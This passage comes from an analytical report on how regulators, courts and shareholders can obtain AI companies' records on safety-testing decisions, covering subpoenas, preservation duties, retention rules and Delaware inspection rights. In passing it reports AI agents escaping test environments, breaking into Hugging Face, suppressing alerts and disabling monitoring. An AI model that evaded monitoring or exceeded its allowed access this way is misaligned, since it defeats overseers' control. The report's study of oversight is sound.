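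The instructions would also make the file more complete than the one the Commerce Department first produced in the census case. OpenAI has to supply every earlier version of each document, and a draft with a single comment on it counts as a separate document. If a draft rule required a person to watch every test and the final rule did not, Alabama would receive both versions. OpenAI must also provide metadata showing who wrote each file and when it was created and last changed, which would make it difficult to backdate a memo.

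OpenAI must preserve everything relevant and report any loss immediately. If a document no longer exists, the company has to name the person who destroyed it and say when, how and why. If it withholds a document as privileged, it has to list the date, subject, author, recipients and basis for the claim, and hand over any part that is not privileged. The person in charge of the response must swear that the search was "diligent, complete, and comprehensive". Discovery can produce most of this too, but often only after months of argument.

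The subpoena is less likely to reveal OpenAI's reasons, because a demand for documents can't make people explain decisions they never wrote down. Request 5 is for a detailed description of the safety measures used in the July testing, but OpenAI would write it after the intrusion, probably with its lawyers' help, so it would have the same weakness as the affidavits in the Memphis highway case. None of the requests covers who approved OpenAI's testing rules or allowed exceptions to them. Request 1 covers everyone involved in the testing, which may be a long list of people who had no say in the rules.

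Request 14 also doesn't clearly cover when OpenAI may release a model or how ChatGPT should respond to a suicidal teenager, because it concerns the safety of evaluations. It probably wouldn't cover the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo could skip the Deployment Safety Board, since that board reviewed releases.

OpenAI has some reasonable grounds to object. The Next Web points out that none of the requests mentions Alabama or its residents, although the state is enforcing its own consumer law. Several requests have no time limit, and a search for all materials about any testing policy could cover much of the safety staff's correspondence. OpenAI could also argue that Alabama's statute, which refers to producing papers, documents and physical evidence, does not require it to compile new lists or descriptions. A judge might well narrow the subpoena on one of these grounds, but the requests for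 existing policies and their drafts look the easiest to defend.

### Naming the staff who raised concerns

Request 8 asks OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has ever raised a concern or complaint about the safety or security of any model testing. Under the subpoena's definitions, that means giving the state their contact details. Request 9 asks for all documents about those concerns.

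The Next Web reads this alongside the letter's demand for whistleblower protection and concludes that the two documents reinforce each other. That conclusion has some merit. If Alabama knows in September that a particular engineer complained, and OpenAI dismisses her in November, the state can ask why. It can also interview her instead of relying on the company's summary of what she said. People who objected openly are already known to their managers, so they lose little if a state official also learns their names.

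The request carries more risk for people who complained quietly. To compile the list, somebody at OpenAI has to search old messages for every person who expressed doubts. An engineer may have told a trusted colleague that a test looked unsafe without wanting the general counsel to know. Her name could reach state investigators and later appear in a court filing, although she never chose to become a witness. That prospect may also make staff more careful about what they write.

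The protections for staff who raised concerns are weaker than the request for their names. The letter's demand has no legal force of its own, and the subpoena doesn't repeat it. Whistleblower laws protect only certain kinds of report, and a casual remark that a test environment needed more work may not qualify. Alabama could have reduced the risk to staff by first asking for the complaints with names replaced by codes, then requesting names only where a complaint proved important. It could also have invited staff to contact investigators directly. A reviewer needs to know that someone warned about a missing safeguard and who received the warning, but often doesn't need to know who gave it.

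### What OpenAI handed over

In August, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical report with the authorities and publish its findings. Such a report can be accurate and useful, but OpenAI decides what goes into it. Alabama had asked for the underlying files. Four days after the deadline, Knowles (2026) reported in *Katherine Robertson* that the state's chief counsel, who had signed the subpoena, said OpenAI had not provided everything requested.

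California has complained in much more detail about OpenAI's cooperation. The state served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and on 16 November it sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company had responded to the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. Those communications described selected security incidents in general terms. According to the state, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

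If this is accurate, the state received almost nothing that would help it review a decision. Blog posts and letters show how OpenAI described the incidents to outsiders, but not what staff had recommended beforehand, which safeguards managers turned down, or why.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without the incident reports. It could include agents that briefly used a website they were supposed to avoid as well as agents that attacked another company. Its significance also depends on whether the incidents came from a thousand tests or ten million, and whether they became more common after OpenAI changed a rule. The state was right to ask for details.

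California also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. If so, staff stopped following a written safety rule that stayed the same, which is the kind of loosening outsiders are least likely to detect. But the paragraph making the allegation doesn't identify the policies, and the state makes all its factual claims on information and belief. The state may have learned about the policies from staff or from OpenAI's own reports. A court would need the text of each policy and evidence of what happened during the tests.

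Some of that evidence may be about software. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on instructions to the models themselves. A log from an automated monitor could show that it missed a warning sign, but not who decided that automated monitoring was enough.

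OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July OpenAI had taken steps that included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He added that it had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information.

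The claim of openness has some support, because OpenAI published some of the evidence Bonta relies on. Boone reports that Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and on a research report it published a month later. OpenAI might also have good reasons to redact details of weaknesses that attackers could still use, and seven weeks is a short time to search a large company's files. But Pusateri, as quoted by Boone, does not say whether OpenAI gave the state any internal documents. That is the most important allegation here, and no court has ruled on it.

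California has asked a judge to enforce the subpoena and has also sued OpenAI. It wants a court to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance and order it to change its practices and give up the profits from them. The lawsuit gives the state access to discovery, which is slower than a subpoena but offers wider tools. The state therefore has two ways of getting the files, but it has had to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law before seeing most of them.

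### Federal demands and the October lawsuits

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its version of an investigative subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An unnamed source gave these details to Curi (2026) for *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Outsiders can't check whether the FTC asked for drafts of safety policies or the names of people who approved them, because the FTC, unlike Alabama, has not published its requests.

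On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). It sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them. Testimony could fill the biggest gap in the Alabama subpoena, because an investigator can ask an executive directly why the company changed a rule. It would also come much sooner after the event than Rosie Campbell's evidence about the GPT-4 release in India. But the executives would be explaining themselves under investigation, so the FTC would need documents to check their testimony against.

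Anthropic has told investors that it expects to remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi wrote that the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. One set of demands is weak evidence, particularly since people elsewhere received them too, but investigators choose their targets. If two companies shorten the same test, the FTC can demand files from only one of them. The FTC's chairman also helps lead President Trump's task force on advanced AI, so the agency is less detached than a judge who reviews whatever case comes before the court.

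State attorneys general have similar freedom, and they don't always begin with an open mind. When the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced its subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), it already described a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" at OpenAI. The state may be right, but it published this conclusion three weeks before the company's documents were due.

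On the day the FTC sent its demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Six of the eight had signed the August letter. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and they mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They also mention agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa included a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is the claim most likely to bring out documents about testing rules. In the other seven cases, lawyers may have to show that a testing document helps prove that OpenAI misled consumers.

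In June, before the intrusion and these lawsuits, a group of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for information about its business practices and the safety of ChatGPT's users. Tom's Hardware (2026) described the subpoena as a step to gather information rather than an accusation, and OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", according to Fortune (2026). Bernard and Hendrix report that the evidence in the October complaints includes whistleblowers' warnings and OpenAI's own published admissions, but they mention no internal files from the June investigation. Either the states had not received any useful documents or they were not ready to reveal them.

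### Earlier access, mostly after an incident

Subpoenas are faster than private lawsuits. Alabama demanded OpenAI's files twelve weeks before four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX on 12 November over escaped agents and other incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports to describe several of the incidents. Private plaintiffs under this California law must also show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general doesn't have to do. The nonprofits still have to get past OpenAI's first motions.

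Even so, Alabama issued its subpoena a month after OpenAI had disclosed the intrusion. To prevent the intrusion, a reviewer would have needed the testing rules, and any complaints about them, in June. Under *Morton Salt*, a federal agency may investigate just to make sure a company is obeying the law, so it doesn't legally have to wait for an incident. But officials have limited staff and many industries to watch, and a quiet change to a testing rule gives them little reason to investigate.

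Consumer protection law also works better against hidden changes than announced ones. A company that promises four weeks of testing and secretly does four days may have deceived its customers. But if it openly replaces the promise with "we test for as long as we consider appropriate", it is hard to say whom it has deceived, and an investigator has a weaker basis for demanding its reasons. Anthropic announced its move away from firm commitments, so a subpoena about that decision would need another basis, such as a misleading statement about the decision's effects. California's attorney general could also request records to enforce the state's frontier AI law. That would help in investigating secret exceptions to a published framework, though a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

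The public may learn very little even when a subpoena succeeds. If OpenAI eventually gave Alabama every draft of its testing rules, the state could close its investigation without publishing any of them. By contrast, documents that California files in its lawsuit will be subject to the same presumption of public access that defeated OpenAI's request for secrecy in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The complaint has already made public the figure of more than 80 incidents. But if California and OpenAI settle before the state files the incident reports, the attorney general's staff may be the only people outside the company who ever read them.

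## Duties to preserve documents and rules on how long to keep them

Companies may lawfully delete most of what their staff write, and a subpoena or discovery request can't recover a chat that a company has already deleted. Two kinds of rule limit what companies may delete. The preservation duty begins when a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, and it covers only material relevant to that lawsuit. Retention rules apply even when the company expects no lawsuit. For example, an accounting firm has to keep its audit papers for seven years.

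US law has no general retention rule for business emails and chats, so a company can set its software to erase them after 30 days or even one day. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted that businesses commonly have document retention policies, partly to keep information away from others, including the government. The Court said a manager does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances.

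### When a company loses evidence

Judges developed the duty to preserve documents case by case. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since December 2015, governs what a federal court can do when a party loses electronic information it should have kept. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), the rule leaves the judge-made duty in place and creates no duty of its own.

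The judge first decides whether the company had a duty to preserve the information when it was lost. If nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit by then, the rule does not apply. If the duty had begun, the judge considers whether the company took reasonable steps, which normally means switching off automatic deletion for the people involved and telling them what to keep. The drafters did not expect perfection, so a company that took sensible precautions but lost a server in a flood should escape sanctions.

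Information counts as lost only if the company can't restore or replace it through further discovery. If a head of product deletes a memo but a researcher still has her copy, the memo isn't lost. Automatic deletion is a greater threat to the record because it can erase every participant's copy of a chat at once.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge might let both sides tell the jury about the missing messages, stop the company from relying on related evidence, or make it pay the costs of the dispute. The extent of the harm is often hard to judge because nobody can read the lost messages, so the rule lets the judge decide which side has to prove prejudice.

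The most severe sanctions require a finding that the company acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". The judge can then presume that the lost material was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the company. Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether intent was necessary. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, lists several that had allowed a jury to draw the unfavourable inference from negligence alone. The rule's drafters rejected that approach because a careless person is as likely to lose a helpful document as a damaging one, while someone who destroys a document on purpose probably thinks it is damaging.

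The drafters were also worried about cost. Their commentary, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, explains that the conflicting standards had led companies to spend too much on preservation. The chair of the drafting subcommittee, quoted in *Amended Rule 37(e)*, hoped the new rule would promote reasonable steps to preserve documents, cure any prejudice and deter deliberate failures. This is fair in a trial between two parties, but a careless deletion hinders someone trying to find out why a company loosened a safety rule as much as a deliberate one does.

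Most of the chatbot injury cases are in California's state courts, where Rule 37(e) doesn't apply. California's rule generally protects a party that lost electronic information through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems, but parties must still preserve evidence once litigation is likely.

Destroying documents can also be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after Arthur Andersen shredded papers from its audits of the energy company Enron, a person who knowingly destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The statute also covers destruction in "contemplation" of an investigation, so an employee who deleted a safety memo to keep it from the Federal Trade Commission could be prosecuted even if no investigation had begun. But prosecutors have to prove the intent to obstruct. The statute also covers only matters within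 the jurisdiction of federal agencies and bankruptcy cases, so it would not normally apply to someone who deleted a memo just to defeat a private injury claim.

### A chat that disappears on 31 March

Suppose the invented company also has a rule that a chatbot fails its pre-release test if more than 1% of its replies to users in distress are unsafe. On 1 March three managers agree in a chat to raise the limit to 3%. One of them writes that the new model scored 2.4% and that the launch can't wait. The company's software deletes all chats after 30 days, so it deletes this one on 31 March. On 10 September the company receives a letter from the injured teenager's parents and, for the first time, expects a lawsuit.

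The company must now stop deleting relevant messages, but its oldest surviving chats date from 11 August, and the March discussion has been gone for more than five months. Nobody had a duty to keep that discussion on 31 March, so the judge can't impose sanctions under Rule 37(e), and deleting it was not a crime unless someone intended to obstruct a federal matter. The parents may find the new 3% limit in a settings file, but they would have to rely on the three managers' memories for the reasons behind it.

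The outcome changes if a dispute already existed. Imagine that on 15 February another family had threatened to sue over an earlier version of the chatbot, claiming that the company tested it too leniently. The managers' chat would be relevant to that claim, so the company would have had to suspend deletion before 31 March. If its IT department forgot, the judge could order measures to repair the harm. If a manager had written "keep this in chat, it'll be gone by April", the judge could find that the deletion was intentional and let the jury assume the chat was unfavorable to the company. The teenager's parents would have a weaker argument than the family that had threatened to sue, since the company had expected a different lawsuit, but the claims are similar enough that a judge might well agree with the parents.

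A letter from a regulator could have the same effect if it came early enough. In August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records of its testing policy. If the company in this example received a similar letter on 20 March, it would have eleven days left to save the chat. A letter in May would come too late to save anything from 1 March.

Now suppose a statute required developers to keep all communications about changes to safety tests for five years. The company would have to keep the chat even if no one had complained. But if it deleted the chat, the parents would not automatically get a sanction. The drafters of Rule 37(e) warned that a separate legal duty to keep a document is not necessarily a duty to keep it for a particular lawsuit, so a retention statute needs its own penalties.

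The largest developers now face so many lawsuits that they may rarely be free of a preservation duty. After the Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, for example, the company could hardly claim not to expect a dispute over its self-harm rules. But those lawsuits give it no reason to preserve a discussion about loosening a test for biological weapons. The preservation duty is therefore weakest for catastrophic risks that nobody has sued over yet.

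### Google's disappearing chats

A large company can lose evidence during litigation even while telling its staff to preserve it, as Google did after the games company Epic sued it in August 2020 over its control of the Android app store. By default, Google deleted one-to-one chats among its employees after 24 hours. It told several hundred employees to preserve relevant documents, but let each of them decide whether to switch on the setting that saved their chats. Many left it off, and some deliberately moved sensitive subjects to chats they knew would be deleted.

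In March 2023 Judge James Donato, of the federal court in San Francisco, found that Google had meant to keep this evidence out of the case. He ordered Google to pay the other side's legal costs over the issue and waited until trial to decide on a further penalty. That December he told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. We can't know how much the instruction mattered, because the jurors had plenty of other evidence and didn't explain their reasoning.

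The US government's two antitrust cases against Google involved the same practice, but neither judge imposed a sanction when ruling on liability. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. He thought the proposed sanctions would not change that conclusion, but warned that a company that leaves preservation to individual employees does so at its own risk. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google in a case about advertising technology. She thought its conduct might well deserve a sanction, but she did not need one to reach her decision.

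Mehta also criticised a training course called "Communicate with Care". It taught employees to assume that outsiders might read what they wrote, to avoid terms such as "market share", and to add a lawyer when writing about certain sensitive subjects. He was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Companies may reasonably train people not to write careless or exaggerated emails, and Rule 37(e) has no penalty for failing to create a document.

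These decisions are reasonable if the aim is to decide who won. Mehta and Brinkema had enough surviving evidence to rule for the government, and Donato's instruction partly made up for the evidence Epic had lost, but none of the decisions recovered the deleted chats. If an AI company deleted its discussion of a safety threshold, a jury might presume that the discussion was damaging, but a reviewer still wouldn't know who objected or whether the managers had considered a safer alternative.

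### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The two main disputes about preserving evidence at AI companies have not concerned safety policies. One, in the copyright suit that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI in December 2023, is about ChatGPT conversations that may show the chatbot reproducing the newspaper's articles.

In January 2024 the *Times* sent OpenAI a letter reminding it to preserve ChatGPT's output. OpenAI continued to delete some conversations, including those users had chosen to erase. On 13 May 2025, more than sixteen months after the suit began, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". OpenAI objected that these conversations would add nothing to the ones it already kept, and that the order overrode its users' privacy.

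Three days later, Wang (2025) refused in *Order* to withdraw the instruction. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If people like that are more likely to delete their conversations, the remaining conversations are not a fair sample. OpenAI had not answered this point, although Wang left open whether keeping everything was proportionate. *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Judge Stein also left the order in place in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

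The two sides later agreed to end the order for new conversations. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty as of 26 September 2025, but required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside. However, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

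In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs but put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 9 July the newspaper and the other news organisations filed a much longer request (News Plaintiffs, 2026), alleging that after the suit began OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations, along with nearly all the logs from its service for software developers, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. They also allege that it kept deleting conversations after Wang's order, including more than a million that they had selected for the sample of 20 million.

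They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on that sample, to treat it as established that ChatGPT regularly reproduced their articles, and to tell the jury so. To prove intent, they point to OpenAI's repeated statements that it had no practical way to search the logs for their work. They say an OpenAI witness contradicted this in April 2026, although most of his testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the motion. A 2025 appeals court decision helps them because it requires them to show only that intent is more likely than not.

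Some of these allegations fit Rule 37(e) better than others. Compressed logs may not count as lost, because OpenAI can restore them at a cost and did so to create the sample. Deleted conversations are harder to replace, especially if Wang's suspicion about the people who delete them is right. Deletions after her order are the most serious, because a court can punish disobedience under a different part of Rule 37 without finding intent to deprive the other side of evidence. But a company that deletes chats at its users' request has an innocent explanation, so the argument for the most severe sanctions depends heavily on whether OpenAI misled the court about its search tools.

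The motion also overstates at least one figure. It accuses OpenAI of replacing 5% of the sample because of deletions and another 5% because of a processing error, but it gives the size of the second group as 731,402 conversations, which is less than 4% of the 20 million in the sample.

OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case". According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), OpenAI described its efforts as one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. The company also accuses the *Times* of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

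No ruling on the July motion appears to be public. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists several court orders from August and October 2026 but none on sanctions, though OpenAI might have left out a ruling against it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge had not decided the central copyright question by early November either.

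OpenAI's privacy objection was serious because the order affected enormous numbers of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The same objection would be much weaker against a duty to keep internal messages about safety rules, because perhaps a few dozen employees discuss a change to a testing threshold, and they are writing about their work on their employer's systems.

### Apple's request for early discovery

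Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, accusing it and several former Apple employees of stealing trade secrets about hardware. In August, Apple alleged that evidence was being destroyed, according to AppleInsider's *New evidence shows OpenAI's trade secret theft & destruction of evidence* (2026). Apple's forensic expert concluded that one of the former employees, Chang Liu, had told a colleague to have her Apple devices "restored", which can erase what is on them. The defendants replied that Apple did not claim that either person had restored or deleted anything.

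On 13 October Judge Edward Davila allowed Apple to collect some evidence early. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that he gave the defendants 14 days to produce copies of devices, materials used in job interviews and messages between Liu and his colleague, but only five days for anything they had already collected. He also allowed Apple to question three people under oath. He declined to decide whether anyone had destroyed evidence, but found Apple's concern about losing logs and other technical traces "well-taken".

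This approach is more useful than a sanction because it can save the evidence itself. Apple had to show only that there was good reason to hurry, not that any evidence had been lost. But Davila refused early access to all of OpenAI's research on batteries and metal finishes, and he told Apple to define other requests more precisely. A plaintiff who suspected that a company was about to lose its messages about a safety test could ask for the same help if they already had a claim to file and could specify fairly precisely what they wanted. The trial will not take place until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

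### What retention rules cover

A retention rule avoids the main problem in the March example because it applies whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit. The strictest of the rules below applies to auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it in 2003 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse. The other rules apply to AI developers.

| Rule | Minimum period | Documents covered | Internal deliberation? |
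|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule on audit records | 7 years after the audit or review ends | Workpapers, memos, correspondence and other communications that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data | Yes, including disagreements about significant matters |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | 10 years after a high-risk system goes on the market | Technical and quality-management documentation, the EU declaration of conformity, and papers from outside assessors | Generally no, though the technical file must explain key design choices |
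| California's SB 53 | 5 years | Information that a developer redacts from the safety documents it publishes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Apparently 5 years, as in California | Apparently the same redacted information | No |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 10 years for model documentation, 5 years for records of serious incidents | Descriptions of the model and records of incidents, plus an account of risk decisions | Partly: key decisions and some justifications, but not the discussion behind them |

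The audit rule is the only one that clearly requires keeping records of dissent. If a junior accountant writes that a client's revenue figures look wrong and the firm signs off on them anyway, it has to keep her memo and the final opinion. It must also keep records of how it resolved a difference in professional judgement. The firm can usually discard duplicates and superseded drafts, but not if they contain information that contradicts its final conclusion on a significant matter. A similar rule for AI developers would have covered the managers' chat of 1 March and any reply from a researcher who thought 3% was too high.

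California's much narrower rule bars a developer from publishing a redacted framework and then destroying the full version, so an investigator can still read the redacted passages three years later. Both state laws also deal with publishing a justification when a framework changes, but neither appears to require a developer to keep the emails that led to the change.

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. The bill would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's and seem to have dropped this requirement. The requirement would have let a reviewer check whether the new model scored 2.4%, though it would not have preserved anyone's reasons for changing a threshold.

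Article 18 of the EU AI Act sets the longest retention period, but it applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and not to frontier models as such. The Code of Practice covers the most capable models, but only for developers that have chosen to sign it. Signatories agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, which is closer to what a reviewer needs than anything in the two American laws. However, a developer can wait to compile that information in one place until the EU's AI Office asks for it. An account written two years after a decision could easily become a justification for it, unless it is based on dated documents from the time.

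Under a broad retention rule, an AI company might have to keep everything written by the people who can approve changes or exceptions to a safety policy, because it would be hard to tell in advance which of thousands of daily messages concern the policy. That burden seems manageable, because storage is cheap and the group is small. Accounting firms have worked under such a rule for more than twenty years. The rule would preserve the messages in case a court or regulator later demanded them, but it would not give the public, or even an injured family, any right to read them.

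A retention rule also wouldn't help if the three managers had settled the matter without writing anything down. The audit rule works partly because a separate standard requires auditors to document their significant findings and the basis for their conclusions. An AI company with no such duty could follow a retention rule and keep its record of the new 3% limit for a decade, yet have no record of the reasons for it.

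## Board minutes and shareholders' right to inspect them

Boards of directors routinely keep minutes, so a company often has a dated record of what its board decided, even when no rule requires the company to explain its decisions. Many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can ask to see those minutes before suing.

### What minutes leave out

A company secretary or a lawyer usually drafts the minutes, and the directors approve them at a later meeting. The minutes normally list who attended, which subjects came up, which advisers spoke and what the board resolved. Many companies discard the drafter's notes afterwards.

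Minutes seldom record who argued for what. Directors act as a group, and lawyers often advise against attributing remarks to individuals because a plaintiff could quote those remarks. A director who wants her dissent recorded usually has to ask. If the board of the invented chatbot company spent an hour arguing about the four-day test, the minutes might read only "Management reported on release readiness and discussion followed."

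The papers that directors receive can be more informative than the minutes. In *NCP v. Odfjell*, a Delaware case decided in August 2026, directors gave conflicting testimony about whether they had discussed a certain matter. *Another Minute About Minutes* (Renck, 2026) reports that the judge found the matter in both the agenda and the slides, and thought it unlikely that the board had skipped a whole section of a two-day meeting. This was a sensible way to establish that the discussion took place, but slides prepared beforehand can't show what persuaded the directors.

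### Which safety decisions reach a board

In the invented example, the head of product shortened the test himself, so there would be no minutes to find. Rewriting a whole policy is more likely to involve the board. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 required the board to approve changes after consulting the company's trust. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, management decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

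Zico Kolter, who chairs that committee, the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused delays many other times. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's restructuring, finds this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The public also doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both answers would probably be in the committee's minutes and papers.

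### Inspecting a company's books and records

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives shareholders a right to inspect certain corporate documents. A shareholder sends the company a written demand under oath that describes the records sought and a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order the inspection.

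Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose, but the shareholder must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *AmerisourceBergen Corporation v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund* (2020). AmerisourceBergen distributed prescription opioids and had faced government investigations and lawsuits over its alleged failure to control suspicious orders. Two shareholder funds asked for board records. The company argued that they had to show wrongdoing serious enough to sue over, but the court disagreed. It also held that shareholders need not say in advance what they will do with the documents, as Morris James (2020) explains.

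This is a low standard, but it requires more than disagreement with a policy. A shareholder who only thinks a company set its cyber threshold too high would probably fail. One who could point to a credible report that managers had skipped a required test, or to a state lawsuit like California's against OpenAI, would have a much better chance. Shareholders already use the right in the AI industry. In May 2026, a Chicago teachers' pension fund sued the server maker Super Micro for records after the federal indictment of an executive accused of diverting billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China, according to *Investor sues tech company Supermicro for records after executive indictment* (Kase, 2026).

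Inspection doesn't make documents public. The company can impose reasonable confidentiality terms, redact passages unrelated to the stated purpose, and withhold privileged legal advice. It can also insist that any complaint the shareholder later files be treated as including everything the company produced, so the shareholder can't quote an alarming line and leave out the reassuring context.

### The closed list of 2025

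Until 2025, Delaware courts let shareholders obtain emails if board papers and other formal records were not enough for their purpose (Perkins Coie, 2025). Even then, emails were the exception, as Morris James (2026) notes in discussing a case under the old law. But some inspections grew until they "almost mimicked full-blown discovery", according to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

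Delaware's legislature responded on 25 March 2025 by limiting what a court can order. The new rules cover demands made after 17 February 2025, according to Goodwin (2025). The amended statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines "books and records" as a list of nine categories, such as the company's charter, its annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. Two of the categories could reveal how a board handled safety. One is the minutes of board and committee meetings, together with records of any action they took. The other is material given to the board or a committee "in connection with actions taken". A safety briefing that led to no decision may therefore fall outside the list, even though a shareholder might want to investigate a board's failure to act on a warning.

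The statute has two exceptions. If a company has no minutes, a court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", but only as far as the shareholder's purpose requires. This exception doesn't cover missing board papers. A court may also order a company to produce specific records of any kind if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are "necessary and essential".

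*Moran v. Unation*, in December 2025, was the first decision to interpret these exceptions. According to A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026), a magistrate held that a document is equivalent to missing minutes if it conveys substantially the same information and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions. Emails in which directors agreed to raise a safety threshold might qualify. The shareholder won nearly everything he asked for, but Unation never appeared in court, so the magistrate accepted all his allegations as true.

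In 2025 the payroll software company Dayforce agreed to sell itself to a private equity firm for $12.3 billion. In its statement to shareholders, the company denied that its chief executive had discussed keeping his job before the deal was signed, but shareholders suspected that he had. The statement also described discussions in private board sessions that had no separate minutes. Dayforce handed over 54 documents, and the shareholders sued for more.

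Mitchell (2026), in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.*, accepted that the unminuted sessions helped to establish a credible basis for suspicion. But she refused to order the company to produce emails or notes from those sessions, because the shareholders had not proved that such records existed or were essential. She ordered it to produce only financial forecasts that the board had reviewed. Her ruling came about ten months after the first demand. It is a magistrate's report, which a judge can review, but it suggests that a gap in the minutes may justify an investigation without entitling shareholders to the documents that would fill the gap.

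The researcher's memo about the four-day test would be very hard to get under these rules. She sent it to the head of product, not the board, so it isn't on the list of records shareholders can inspect. To use the wider exception, a shareholder would have to identify the memo and prove it was essential without having read it, though a leak that quoted it would help.

### When silence in the minutes becomes evidence

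Shareholders often want minutes to bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. They normally have to plead detailed facts before they can get discovery, so an inspection may be their only way to see internal documents in time.

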